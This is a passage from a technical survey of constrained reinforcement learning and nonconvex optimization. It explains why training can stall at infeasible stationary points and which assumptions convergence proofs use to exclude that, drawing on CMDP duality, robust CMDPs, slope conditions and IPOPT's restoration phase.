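### What a zero duality gap adds

Many papers on constrained reinforcement learning rely on a zero duality gap. For each multiplier λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies is an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best feasible reward. Ding and colleagues recall that the gap is zero for a CMDP if some policy meets the limit with room to spare. They also bound the best multiplier by

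λ* ≤ (best feasible reward − reward of the spare policy) / (its margin below the limit).

In the file-format example with a visible first action, the best feasible policy starts with *a* half of the time and then repeats its first choice. Its cost is 0.2 and its reward is 0.5. Always choosing *a* earns no reward and keeps the cost 0.2 below the limit, so the bound on λ* is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. λ* is exactly 2.5, and the Lagrangian's highest value there is 0.5, the same as the best feasible policy's reward, so the duality gap is zero.

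This settles whether a suitable Lagrange multiplier exists, but not whether training will find the right policy for it. The Lagrangian's maximum is taken over all policies, and a gradient method may stop at a policy with a lower value. Ding and colleagues note that an earlier duality analysis assumed an oracle for this nonconvex optimization.

Even a perfect search can return an infeasible policy. At λ = 2.5, always choosing a and always choosing b both reach 0.5, but the second has a cost of 0.4. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues point out this problem in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) for CMDPs whose feasible policies must randomize. One remedy is to average the results of many updates. In their random test problems with a single transition model, averaging the occupancy measures gave a nearly optimal policy, but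 averaging the action probabilities did not.

The duality gap can be nonzero when the policy cannot see its first action. In that version, the best feasible reward is about 0.110, while the lowest Lagrangian bound is still 0.5. This gap of about 0.39 arises because the policy must use the same p twice.

### Limited memory and shared parameters

A memoryless policy acts only on its current observation, so it must use the same action probabilities in all states that produce the same observation. The extreme case is a blind policy, which observes nothing and so uses the same action probabilities at every step, as in the original file-format example.

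Müller and Montúfar show how this changes the geometry. For a blind policy with two actions, every pair of states must satisfy

ω(s₁, a₁)ω(s₂, a₂) = ω(s₁, a₂)ω(s₂, a₁).

Under this equation, the two actions occur in the same ratio in both states. Because the equation involves products, a mixture of two solutions is usually not a solution. An equal mixture of "always a" and "always b" produces episodes that never combine formats, and its cost is 0.2. The blind policy with p = 0.5 combines formats in half of its episodes, and its cost is 0.6. The straight path that excluded traps in the fully observed problem therefore leaves the set of blind policies.

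Müller and Montúfar also bound the number of stationary points. For a blind policy with two actions and generic rewards and transitions, the number of stationary points strictly between the ends of the policy's range is at most the number of states. They found examples with strict local optima at both ends, the same pattern as the two minima at p = 0 and p = 1.

Finding a feasible blind policy can be hard for any algorithm. Vlassis, Littman and Barber proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) that it is NP-hard to decide whether some blind policy achieves a given cost. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

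Their proof turns a graph into a decision problem. Each node becomes a state and also an action that leads to that state. Apart from a constant, the cost of a blind policy that chooses node i with probability p_i is

Σ pᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢpⱼ,

where the second sum runs over pairs of connected nodes. The lowest possible value is 1/α, where α is the size of the largest set of nodes with no two connected. A policy can meet the cost limit only if the graph has a large enough set of this kind, and finding the largest one is a classic NP-hard problem.

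The edges of a cube give a small example of a stationary point that violates its limit. A policy that puts probability ½ on each of two opposite corners has a cost of ½. The best policy spreads probability evenly over four corners, no two of them adjacent, and has a cost of ¼. At the first policy, the slope of the cost is the same for all eight corners, so shifting probability between them doesn't change the cost to first order. Any limit between ¼ and ½ therefore makes the first policy an infeasible stationary point. It is not a local minimum, because moving a small probability t from one of its two corners evenly onto that corner's three neighbors lowers the cost by 2t²/3. A gradient method started exactly there would not move, but a little noise could let it escape.

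A neural network can distinguish states, unlike a blind policy, but it cannot set the action probabilities in every state separately, because the same weights θ determine its behavior in many of them. By the chain rule, the gradient of the cost with respect to θ is its gradient with respect to the action probabilities multiplied by the derivatives of those probabilities with respect to θ. This product can be zero even though the cost has a downhill direction in the space of all policies. That can happen if the network cannot make the change that would lower the cost, or can make it only together with changes elsewhere that cancel the gain.

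For such restricted policies, Ding and colleagues prove convergence only up to an approximation error, which depends on how well the network's parameters can express the required updates. The theorem doesn't rule out a trap if this error is larger than the constraint violation there. More expressive networks should reduce the error, but a network's size alone isn't enough to conclude that it has no traps.

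### Limits that must hold in several environments

A designer may not know exactly how the environment behaves. A car might have to stay under its collision limit on dry roads and on icy ones, with the same policy in both. A robust CMDP describes this with a set of transition models, called the uncertainty set, and applies each limit to the worst of them:

max over P of J_c(π, P) ≤ d.

The argument for several costs works because a weighted sum of costs under one transition model is also a cost under that model. It fails here because the average of a cost on dry roads and a cost on icy roads is generally not the cost of any single environment, so gradient dominance does not apply to it.

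In 2024 Kitamura and colleagues showed that canceling gradients can trap a Lagrangian method. They constructed robust CMDPs with two environments, one the worst case for the objective and the other for the constraint. At a certain policy, changing the action improves the objective in the first environment but worsens the constraint in the second, and the two gradients cancel. The policy is a strict local minimum of the Lagrangian, which is minimized here because the objective is also a cost. Its value is at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)) above the best value, or about 1.69 for γ = 0.9. The construction satisfies coverage, and with a suitable constraint limit, this happens at the optimal multiplier.

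The paper proposed avoiding the conflict by setting a budget for the objective, as in So and Fan's method, so that each update follows only one of the two gradients. It claimed that, under coverage, every stationary point of the resulting problem was a global optimum, and that the method would therefore always find a nearly optimal policy.

An erratum now withdraws that guarantee. Where several worst cases tie at a policy, the proof treated each tied gradient separately, but a stationary point only requires that some weighted average of them offer no decrease. The erratum gives a one-dimensional example with gradients of −1 and 1 and moves between −1 and 1. Each gradient alone allows a decrease of 1, but their average is zero and allows none. According to the 2026 paper, an earlier proof by Wang, Ho and Petrik for robust problems without constraints also fails, for a different reason.

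The 2024 paper's experiments do not depend on the faulty proof. In random problems with five constraints, averaged over 10 seeds, the method quickly reached feasible policies in all three settings tested, while the plain Lagrangian found no feasible policy in one of the robust settings. Traps may therefore be uncommon in random problems of this size, though ten seeds are too few to estimate how uncommon.

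### A robust trap with two models

The 2026 paper gives an explicit counterexample with three states, two actions, two models and γ = 0.9. States s₁ and s₂ have zero cost, and leaving the third state, s₊, incurs a cost of 1. In the first model, action a₁ keeps the system in s₁ or moves it from s₂ to s₁ at no cost. Action a₂ keeps it in s₂ or moves it from s₁ to s₂ through s₊. The second model swaps the roles of s₁ and s₂. Episodes start in s₁ and s₂ with probability 0.45 each and in s₊ with probability 0.1, so coverage holds.

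A policy that always chooses a₁ incurs a cost only when an episode starts in s₊, so its expected cost is 0.1 in both models. A policy that always chooses a₂ also incurs a cost when the episode starts on the wrong side, so its expected cost is 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505 in both models.

Now start from always a₂ and raise the probability of a₁ slightly in one state. The expected cost changes at these rates:

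| Where a₁ becomes more likely | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | −0.04 | +7.33 |
| s₂ | +7.33 | −0.04 |

In the first model, choosing a₁ in s₁ delays the cost slightly, which is a small gain because of discounting. In the second model, the same choice moves the system away from the cost-free side, and returning incurs a cost. The cost in either model could be lowered on its own, but any small change to the policy of always choosing a₂ raises the larger of the two costs, so this policy is a strict local minimum of the worst-case cost. Kitamura and colleagues prove that subgradient descent started from this policy with a small step size η never changes any action probability by more than 3η.

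This is presented as a cost-minimization problem, but setting a limit on the cost makes it a constrained one. For any limit of at least 0.1 and below 0.505, always choosing a₁ is feasible and always choosing a₂ is an infeasible trap. The policy depends on the full state, with separate action probabilities for each state, and every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Only the second transition model is new.

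Separate multipliers for the two models would rarely help. The weighted cost falls in some direction only if one multiplier is more than about 180 times the other. The violation at the trap is the same in both models, so dual ascent raises both multipliers at the same rate, and they stay equal if they start equal.

### How hard feasibility can be, and what remains open

In the counterexample's two models, the behavior of s₁ determines the behavior of s₂. Researchers often rule out such links because, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains, finding an optimal robust policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even convex ones. An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if the transition for each state–action pair can vary independently of all others. For a single cost, this restores gradient dominance, because each policy has a worst-case model that gives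 the highest future cost for every action at once. An action that improves on the policy in that model also improves on it in every other worst-case model.

Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2026 that, with several costs, deciding whether a robust CMDP has any feasible policy is NP-hard even when the transition set is sa-rectangular. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that meet at least one of the three conditions in every clause.

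In the encoding, the worst case determines the clause. The policy picks one of the clause's three variables and then sets it to true or false. Each clause has its own cost, which is lower if the chosen value satisfies it. This value cannot depend on which clause led to the variable, so it must be the same for all clauses. A feasible policy exists exactly when one assignment satisfies every clause. If none does, every policy exceeds at least one cost limit by γ²/(2(2 − γ)) or more, which is about 0.37 for γ = 0.9.

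In these problems, an algorithm can compute every worst-case cost and its gradient quickly. But unless P = NP, no method that uses them can find a feasible policy in a reasonable number of updates in every such problem that has one. This NP-hardness result concerns only the worst case, so it does not establish how often a designer would meet a hard instance.

An important case between these results is the s-rectangular set, where the worst case is chosen independently for each state but jointly for all actions in that state. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, so feasibility with several costs is NP-hard here too. With a single cost, it is an open question whether methods that follow the policy gradient always reach the optimum. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that adapted versions of classical fixed-point algorithms can compute optimal policies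 for such sets efficiently, and *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes several faster variants, but these algorithms do not follow the policy gradient. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that methods that do follow it will always reach the optimum, and they give one s-rectangular example that has gradient dominance although it meets neither of their two sufficient conditions.

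## What do convergence proofs assume in order to exclude the failure?

When constraints are nonconvex, a convergence proof without special assumptions cannot rule out convergence to an infeasible stationary point. Proofs that do rule it out assume that training starts from a feasible policy, that the violation has at least some minimum slope at every violating policy, or that the constraints are convex. Proofs in safe reinforcement learning mostly rely on versions of the minimum-slope assumption. That assumption is false in the two-action example, and there is no practical way to check it over all the parameters of a large network.

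### The three-outcome guarantee

If the objective and constraints are smooth and the iterates stay bounded, a well-designed local method approaches one of three kinds of point:

- a KKT point
- a feasible point that satisfies only the Fritz John conditions, because the constraints are degenerate there
- an infeasible stationary point

In 2011 Cartis, Gould and Toint bounded how long one penalty method can take. Lin, Ma and Xu (2019) report in *Inexact Proximal-Point Penalty Methods for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization* that this method ends either near a KKT point or at an infeasible point that is nearly stationary for the summed violation v. For a tolerance ε, it solves at most on the order of ε⁻² subproblems if the penalty stays bounded and ε⁻⁵ otherwise. With ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, that is 10,000 subproblems or 10 billion. Lin and colleagues also describe an augmented Lagrangian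 method that needs about ε⁻³ steps without special assumptions, but it too may return an infeasible stationary point. Melcher, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Semi-Infinite Nonconvex Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that the classical augmented Lagrangian, trust-region and sequential quadratic programming methods may also return such points.

The three-outcome guarantee still excludes false convergence. For example, it rules out convergence to x = −1.127, where the interior-point solver jammed. A small step to the right from that point reduces the violation, so the point is not one of the three allowed outcomes.

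### Why a local method cannot guarantee more

A small change to the two-action example shows why the third outcome is hard to remove. In the original problem, the program never loses data if it uses format a both times. Suppose instead that it always does. The expected cost becomes

J_c(p) = 0.4 + 1.2p − 0.6p².

This cost increases with p, from 0.4 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, so no policy meets the limit of 0.2. Always choosing b now comes closest to the limit, so it is correct for a method to stop there.

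At p = 0, however, the two problems have the same cost, slope and reward. A method that starts there and uses only values and slopes at the points it visits must therefore behave identically in both. If it stops, it misses the feasible policies of the original problem. To find them, it would have to keep moving in a direction that at first increases the violation. More data from p = 0 would not help, because every episode there consists of two b's and gives no information about the cost of two a's.

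A global search would solve this problem easily because it has only one parameter. Trying ten values of each parameter takes ten evaluations here, but 10²⁰ for a policy with 20 parameters. Li and colleagues justify their regularity condition on the grounds that no polynomial-time method can find even a nearly feasible point of an arbitrary nonlinear system, a claim that assumes P ≠ NP.

### Starting from a feasible policy

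The simplest remedy is to start on the right side of the limit. Consider a quadratic penalty with coefficient β, and a method that never makes the penalized objective worse. At a feasible starting point x₀ the penalty is zero, so every later point x satisfies

f(x) + (β/2)‖[c(x)]₊‖² ≤ f(x₀),

where [c(x)]₊ is the vector of constraint values with the negative ones set to zero. If the objective can improve by at most R, then

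‖[c(x)]₊‖ ≤ √(2R/β).

In the two-action example, always choosing action a is a feasible start, and the reward can rise by at most 1. Once β exceeds 50, the bound rules out the trap at p = 0, where the violation is 0.2. Keeping the violation below 0.01 requires a β of 20,000. A feasible start is therefore not enough without a strong penalty. With a weak penalty, such as λ below 0.5 in the earlier calculation, maximizing the reward moves even a feasible policy into the trap.

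Lin and colleagues prove that their penalty method, started from a feasible point, finds a nearly feasible and nearly stationary point in about ε⁻⁴ gradient steps, up to logarithmic factors. They need no condition on the slope of the violation, but they do not establish complementary slackness, the requirement that each multiplier times its constraint value be close to zero.

This assumption is more practical than the others because a team can test it by measuring the constraint cost of one policy. Some tasks have an obvious candidate policy. For example, a robot that stands still seldom collides with anything. In other tasks, finding the first feasible policy is the hard part.

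### A minimum slope for the violation

The other common remedy is to assume that the violation always has a usable slope. Take the squared violation φ(x) = ½‖[c(x)]₊‖², whose gradient is J(x)ᵀ[c(x)]₊. Melcher and colleagues use a condition that, for a fixed set of constraints, has the form

‖J(x)ᵀ[c(x)]₊‖ ≥ (1/μ)‖[c(x)]₊‖^(2q),

for some μ > 0 and some exponent q between 0 and 1. It is a Łojasiewicz inequality, a type of bound in which the size of a function's gradient is at least some power of the function's height above a reference value. If the left side is zero, the right side must be zero too, so every stationary point of φ is feasible.

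With a single constraint, dividing both sides by c(x) gives

‖∇c(x)‖ ≥ c(x)^(2q−1)/μ wherever c(x) > 0.

For q = ½, the right side is the constant 1/μ, so the constraint must have at least that slope at every violating point. Most papers use this version, also called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. A larger q lets the slope shrink as the violation approaches zero, but the guaranteed convergence is slower. Melcher and colleagues prove that their method brings the violation below ε within about ε^(−6q) iterations. For ε = 0.01, that is on the order of a million iterations at q = ½ and a billion at q = ¾.

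A lower bound on the slope of the constraint violation rules out infeasible stationary points if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the objective's gradient is never larger than G and the violation's slope is at least σ at every infeasible point. At an infeasible stationary point of the penalized objective f(x) + λ·max{c(x), 0}, the gradients of the objective and the penalty would have to cancel. If λ is larger than G/σ, the penalty's gradient is always larger than the objective's, so they can't cancel and every stationary point must be feasible. *Constrained Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with One Projection* uses this argument to allow any starting point, feasible or not. Its method takes about ε⁻⁴ noisy gradients and then moves once to the nearest feasible point, which lies close to an approximate KKT point.

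The final step adds a second, substantial assumption, that an oracle can return an exact nearest feasible point. The paper contains no claim that an efficient algorithm for this exists when the constraints are nonconvex. Anyone with such an oracle could also use it to find a feasible policy before training.

Papers differ in where the slope bound must hold. Lin and colleagues require it at every point of a bounded domain, while Li and colleagues require it only at the points their augmented Lagrangian method visits. Both analyses give about ε⁻³ gradient steps. The difference matters for one of Li and colleagues' test problems, which minimizes xᵀQx subject to xᵀBx = 1, where B is a positive definite matrix. At the origin, the constraint function xᵀBx − 1 equals −1 and its gradient is zero, so the origin is an infeasible stationary point. The bound therefore fails over the whole space, but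 it can hold along a run that stays away from the origin.

*A Feasible-Direction-Type Method for Nonconvex Optimization with Infeasible Starts* (Li and Milz, 2026) assumes there is a procedure that, from any point, cuts the violation by a fixed fraction without moving far. If each step cuts the violation by 10% and moves no farther than the current violation, repeating it leads to a feasible point at most ten times the initial violation away. The paper shows that ordinary gradient steps on φ provide such a procedure under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. The method reaches an approximate Fritz John point in about ε⁻² main iterations. It does not need the usual constraint qualifications, the conditions that guarantee multipliers at an optimum, but it still needs the slope of φ.

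### The slope condition in the two-action example

The two-action example has one constraint, so the condition with q = ½ reduces to a question about the cost's slope. Is there a positive ν that the slope never falls below at any violating p? At the ends of the range, only the part of the slope that the policy can use counts. Lin and colleagues write this as

ν·‖[c(x)]₊‖ ≤ dist(J(x)ᵀ[c(x)]₊, −N(x)),

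where N(x), the normal cone, contains the directions that point straight out of the allowed range, and dist is the distance to the set. At p = 0 the violation is 0.2 and the gradient of φ is 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. The set −N(0) contains all nonnegative numbers, including 0.24, so the distance is zero. The condition becomes 0.2ν ≤ 0, which is false for every positive ν.

| p | Violation | Usable slope of the cost |
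|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.304 | 0.88 |
| 0.375 | 0.425 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.200 | 1.20 |

The versions of the condition in the one-projection paper and in Li and Milz fail at p = 0 for the same reason. Parameterizing p with a logit does not make the condition hold, because the slope approaches zero as p falls while the violation stays near 0.2.

The condition also fails at p = 0.375, where the cost peaks, but the slightest disturbance moves the policy off this point, so it is not a trap in the same sense. A slope bound over the whole range therefore excludes more than the intended failure. It rules out any cost function that peaks above its limit in the interior of the parameter space, even if gradient descent would easily leave the peak.

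The condition does hold on part of the range. If p may not go below 0.5, the usable slope at every violating policy is at least 0.4. The reward's slope is 1 in size, so by the balance argument the penalty must be above 1/0.4 = 2.5. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a penalty of 2.5 led to the safe policy from any start above 0.5. The assumption is true exactly where this method would have worked, but identifying that region requires already knowing the shape of the cost.

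Melcher and colleagues argue that their condition holds for networks with smooth activation functions because analytic functions satisfy Łojasiewicz inequalities, but the classical inequality does not imply their condition. It is local and compares a function with its value at a nearby stationary point, while the convergence proof requires a comparison with zero, the value at a feasible point. The two-action cost is a polynomial, so it is analytic with or without the logit, yet at p = 0.375 its slope is zero and the violation is 0.425.

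The assumption also affects what the algorithm does. The formula for the multiplier divides by the squared slope of the constraint, so the multiplier could grow without bound where the slope vanishes. To prevent this, the algorithm sets the multiplier to zero when the product of the violation and the slope is zero. Under the slope condition, this happens only when the constraint holds, but without that condition it can also happen at an infeasible stationary point. A run at p = 0.375 would then be updated using only the reward, which lowers p and moves the policy toward the trap.

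### Convex constraints

When a constraint is convex, a proof needs to assume a minimum slope only at the boundary of the feasible region, because the slope of a convex function never decreases along a straight line leading out of that region. The one-projection paper therefore assumes a slope of at least σ where c(x) = 0, and proves that the distance from any point to the feasible region is at most [c(x)]₊/σ. The cost in the two-action example is not convex, so a nonzero slope at the boundary does not rule out a zero slope elsewhere. The slope has magnitude 1.65 at the boundary, p ≈ 0.890, but drops to zero at p = 0.375.

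Lin and colleagues obtain their fastest rate, about ε^(−5/2) gradient steps, for convex constraints. They assume Slater's condition, which requires that some point strictly satisfy every inequality, but the algorithm doesn't need that point as an input. Li and colleagues prove that linear equations with upper and lower bounds on the variables satisfy the slope condition whenever a feasible point exists.

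These results don't directly apply to neural network policies, because J_c is generally not convex in θ. Gradient dominance can replace convexity under the three conditions given earlier. When those conditions fail, the proofs must assume a feasible starting point or a slope bound.

### What noise changes

Reinforcement learning estimates its gradients from sampled episodes, which complicates the guarantees and their assumptions. Much of the relevant theory concerns stochastic versions of sequential quadratic programming. At each step, this method replaces the objective with a quadratic model and the constraints with linear approximations, then solves the simpler problem. If the constraint gradients are linearly dependent, there may be no step that satisfies all the linearized constraints.

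Many analyses exclude this failure by assuming that the constraint gradients are linearly independent everywhere, by a fixed margin. For equality constraints, this assumption is a slope condition in another form. If the smallest singular value of the Jacobian is at least s > 0, then ‖J(x)ᵀc(x)‖ ≥ s‖c(x)‖, and no infeasible stationary point can exist. The 2025 method of Berahas, Shi and Zhou allows dependent gradients, so its analysis must include infeasible stationary points among the possible outcomes, as *MoSSP* does.

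Noise also weakens the guarantees, many of which hold only on average. An expected squared violation of 0.0001 is consistent with 99 runs that satisfy the limit and one that exceeds it by 0.1, half of the allowance in the two-action example. Other guarantees hold with a stated probability. In the one-projection paper, the returned point is close to an approximate KKT point with probability at least 2/3. It is always feasible, but only because of the projection oracle.

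The same paper allows noise in the objective but assumes exact values and gradients for the constraint. That assumption suits a constraint measured on a fixed dataset, but not a collision rate, which a team has to estimate from episodes just as it estimates the reward. If the gradient estimate from one episode has a standard deviation of 1, distinguishing a slope of 0.01 from zero at two standard errors takes about 40,000 episodes for a single policy.

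Noise can help a run leave a peak or a saddle point without making the policy feasible. From p = 0.375, a disturbance in either direction starts the policy moving, but the reward favors the direction that leads to p = 0. Once the policy is there, the average update points back toward p = 0 after every disturbance.

### Assumptions in safe reinforcement learning

Tessler and colleagues assume that every local minimum of the cost is feasible. This is weaker than assuming a slope bound over the whole space, because it allows peaks and saddle points where the cost is above the limit. In the two-action example, the assumption allows the peak at p = 0.375 and fails only at p = 0.

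Whether even this assumption holds depends on the parameterization. With a logit, the policy never reaches p = 0 at any finite parameter, so there is no infeasible local minimum and the assumption holds, but a run can still drift toward the violating policy. Proofs prevent unbounded drift by keeping the parameters in a bounded set. The lower end of that set then becomes an infeasible local minimum, which makes the assumption false again.

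A recent proof for drones assumes a slope bound directly. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) train a four-rotor drone to fly to a target without hitting obstacles. Their simulator is differentiable, so they can calculate the gradient of the whole flight with the chain rule instead of estimating it by trial and error. They update the policy and a multiplier λ in the usual way, with λ on a slower timescale. Their theorem assumes that the parameters stay in a bounded set and that the gradient of the safety cost has size at least ν wherever the cost is above its limit or within a small margin δ below it.

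The proof has two steps. First, when λν is larger than the largest gradient of the objective, every sufficiently small update near or above the limit lowers the safety cost, which keeps the multiplier bounded. This step fails in a trap. Second, if the cost stayed above the limit by some fixed amount forever, the multiplier would grow without bound, because its step sizes have an infinite sum. That would contradict the first step, so the cost must keep returning to the limit or below it, to within any tolerance.

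Tan and colleagues describe this result as convergence to a feasible policy under mild assumptions, but the theorem establishes only that nearly feasible policies recur throughout training. It does not guarantee that the last policy is one of them. A run whose cost kept swinging between 0.1 above the limit and 0.1 below it would satisfy the conclusion. A team relying on the theorem would have to measure the cost during training and save a policy when its cost was low enough.

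It is also hard to call the bound mild when it fails in a problem with one parameter. The drone's cost function makes the bound harder to satisfy. To stop severe collisions from dominating the gradient, the cost levels off as the drone goes deeper into an obstacle. It follows a hyperbolic tangent, whose slope falls to about 1% of its peak when its argument reaches 3. The safety gradient therefore tends to be weakest in the worst collisions, where the theorem still requires it to be at least ν. Some positive ν may exist on a bounded set, but a tiny ν requires a very large multiplier.

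In their analysis of primal-dual natural policy gradient, Ding and colleagues accept an approximation error instead of assuming that traps are absent. This is the error described earlier for policies that cannot set the action probabilities in each state separately, and more training does not remove it. Their guarantee covers reward and cost averaged over the updates.

### Are these assumptions reasonable?

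There are good reasons to make these assumptions. Some condition is unavoidable, and excluding the infeasible outcome lets researchers compare how quickly methods reach a feasible one. For example, Lin et al. and Li et al. both noticed that an earlier proof for an augmented Lagrangian method supported a rate of ε⁻⁴ rather than the published ε⁻³. Both groups then achieved ε⁻³ with new methods under the same kind of slope condition.

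The condition also holds in some useful cases. Li and colleagues list linear constraints, eigenvalue problems, and clustering problems. Li and Milz show that it holds when φ is convex and grows at least quadratically with distance from the feasible region. The algorithms generally do not need the value of ν, as long as it exists. Melcher and colleagues trained small networks on two tasks at once, with a limit on the loss of one task, and the violation converged toward zero. This is encouraging, but a successful run only requires a usable slope along its own path, so it does not show that the condition holds elsewhere.

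Most of these conditions must hold at every violating point, but a training run visits few such points. A team can calculate the ratio ‖J(x)ᵀ[c(x)]₊‖/‖[c(x)]₊‖ at the policies a run visits, but a ratio well above zero at one policy implies little about policies the run has not reached. Since ν is unknown, the team also cannot use the theorems' step counts to decide how long to train. If a run still violates its constraints after a million updates, the theorem may not apply, or ν may just be small.

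For a neural network policy, a theorem of this kind shows only that the method will satisfy the constraints if the violation has no flat regions or local minima where training could get stuck. It doesn't show whether such traps exist, which is what a team worried about them needs to know. Unlike the absence of traps, a feasible starting policy is an assumption that the team can verify before training.

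| Work | Assumption that bears on feasibility | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cartis, Gould and Toint | None on the slope of the violation | Near a KKT point, or at an infeasible stationary point |
| Lin and colleagues | Feasible start | Nearly feasible and stationary, without complementary slackness |
| Lin and colleagues | Slope bound at every point of the domain | Approximate KKT point |
| Lin and colleagues | Convex constraints and Slater's condition | Approximate KKT point, at the fastest rate |
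| Li and colleagues | Slope bound at the points visited | Approximate KKT point |
| Melcher and colleagues | Łojasiewicz inequality for the squared violation | Approximate KKT point, at a rate that depends on the exponent |
| *Constrained Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with One Projection* | Slope bound at every violating point, and a projection oracle | Feasible point, near an approximate KKT point with probability at least 2/3 |
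| Li and Milz | Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for the squared violation | Approximate Fritz John point |
| Tessler and colleagues | Every local minimum of the cost is feasible | Convergence to a feasible policy |
| Ding and colleagues | A policy with room to spare | Convergence on average, up to a parameterization error |
| Tan and colleagues | Cost gradient of at least ν near and above the limit | Nearly feasible policies keep recurring |

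## How do solvers and safe reinforcement learning algorithms try to restore feasibility?

Classical solvers and safe reinforcement learning algorithms both try to restore feasibility by setting the objective aside, wholly or partly, and moving in a direction that lowers the violation. This helps when the objective conflicts with the constraints, when each update is too short to reach the limit, or when a multiplier adjusts too slowly. It does not move a policy out of a local minimum of the violation.

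### The filter in IPOPT

*On the Implementation of an Interior-Point Filter Line-Search Algorithm* (Wächter and Biegler, 2004) describes IPOPT, an open-source solver with a built-in remedy for the jamming in the example Wächter and Biegler had published four years earlier. Like other interior-point methods, IPOPT uses slack variables and keeps them positive with a barrier term in the objective. It evaluates each trial point x by the barrier objective φ(x) and the violation θ(x), which is the sum of the absolute errors in the equations.

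A penalty method would add the two numbers together with some weight. IPOPT keeps them apart and accepts a trial point if it improves on the current point x_k in either respect:

θ(x) ≤ (1 − 10⁻⁵)θ(x_k) or φ(x) ≤ φ(x_k) − 10⁻⁵θ(x_k).

When the violation is already small and a step is predicted to improve the objective a lot, the solver accepts the step only if it does improve the objective. Without this rule, the solver could settle at a feasible point that is far from optimal.

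Accepting either kind of progress could let the solver cycle, lowering the violation in one step and raising it again in the next. IPOPT therefore keeps a list, called the filter, of pairs (θ, φ) from earlier points. It rejects a trial point unless the point improves on every listed pair in at least one of the two numbers.

If IPOPT rejects a trial point, it halves the step and tries again. The shortest step it allows is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the computed direction, so it can halve a full step about 21 times before it abandons that direction and enters the restoration phase. It enters this phase directly if the linear equations for the direction are too badly conditioned to solve.

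### The restoration phase

IPOPT first tries a mild form of restoration. It keeps taking ordinary steps without consulting the filter, as long as each one reduces the total error in the optimality equations by at least 0.1%. If that fails, it drops the original objective and minimizes

‖c(x)‖₁ + (ζ/2)‖D(x − x_R)‖²

within the bounds on the variables. The first term is the violation. The second is a small penalty for moving away from x_R, the point where restoration began, with D a scaling matrix. The penalty discourages large jumps that might ruin the objective, and its weight ζ shrinks toward zero as restoration proceeds.

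To keep this problem smooth, IPOPT adds two nonnegative variables to each equation, one for any excess and one for any shortfall, and minimizes their sum. The equations then always have a solution, so the conflict that stops an ordinary interior-point method cannot arise. IPOPT solves this new problem with the same algorithm.

IPOPT returns to its main algorithm once the current point passes the filter and its constraint violation is at least 10% lower than at x_R. If restoration converges first, IPOPT stops and prints "Converged to a point of local infeasibility. Problem may be infeasible."

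According to the manual from COIN-OR, the open-source project that distributes IPOPT, this exit means that restoration found a minimizer of the summed violation that is not feasible. The problem may be infeasible, or the algorithm may just be stuck. The manual suggests examining the returned point to find which constraint is responsible, and starting from a different point if the user believes the problem is feasible. "Minimizer" is slightly too strong, because the stopping test is first order and Wächter and Biegler guarantee only a stationary point in general.

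Two other exit messages are easy to confuse with this one, but neither shows that the solver has reached an infeasible stationary point. "Restoration Failed!" means that restoration could not find an acceptable point, possibly because of degenerate constraints or wrong derivatives. "Search Direction is becoming Too Small" means that the solver is making very little progress.

The local-infeasibility message sometimes appears for feasible problems. Wächter and Biegler found 14 test problems on which IPOPT stopped at a stationary point of the constraint violation. At least one of two other solvers solved 3 of them. Both failed on the remaining 11, which may be infeasible.

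The result of restoration also depends on how violation is measured. In the earlier example of false convergence, following the summed violation downhill would leave the point where the interior-point method got stuck, but it would end at x = −1, which restoration would correctly report as a local minimum of the violation. Following the squared violation downhill would lead to the solution.

### Restoration in the two-action example

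In the two-action example, the policy uses format a with probability p both times, and the violation is

0.2 + 1.2p − 1.6p²

wherever that is positive. Moving from p = 0.2 toward zero lowers the violation and raises the reward, so both of the filter's tests favor the move toward the trap.

Suppose restoration begins at p = 0.2, where the violation is 0.376. Restoration lowers p to reduce the violation, which has fallen by 10% at p ≈ 0.142. If the filter accepts that point, the main algorithm takes over again and also lowers p. Once restoration begins below p ≈ 0.019, where the violation is already less than 0.223, it cannot achieve another 10% reduction nearby because the violation cannot fall below 0.2 on this side of the peak. Restoration therefore continues to p = 0.

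At p = 0 the violation has a slope of 1.2, and the multiplier of 1.2 on the bound p ≥ 0 balances it. This satisfies the stopping test, so restoration stops there and IPOPT would report local infeasibility. The report is correct because p = 0 minimizes the violation locally, but every policy from p ≈ 0.890 upward is feasible. The same procedure started at p = 0.5 would raise p and reach the feasible region.

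The penalty for distance does not change this. Wächter and Biegler note that if its weight is small enough, the restoration problem amounts to finding the feasible point closest to x_R. From p = 0.2, the closest feasible point is p ≈ 0.890, which is on the far side of the peak, so a local method has no downhill path to it.

### A method without a separate phase

Burke and colleagues wanted to avoid switching between two algorithms. At every iteration, their method solves at most two small problems, both based on linear approximations of the constraints. For inequality constraints, the first is to find the step d that minimizes

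Σ max{c_i(x) + ∇c_i(x)ᵀd, 0} + ½dᵀHd,

where H is a matrix that describes curvature. The objective plays no part, so the solution d₁ shows how much the violation could fall. The second problem brings the objective back with a weight ρ. It must keep every linearized constraint that d₁ satisfied, while a penalty discourages violation of the rest. Its solution is d₂.

The method then mixes the two steps,

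d = wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂,

and chooses the smallest w for which d achieves at least a fraction β of the reduction in violation that d₁ predicts. The objective can influence everything beyond that minimum.

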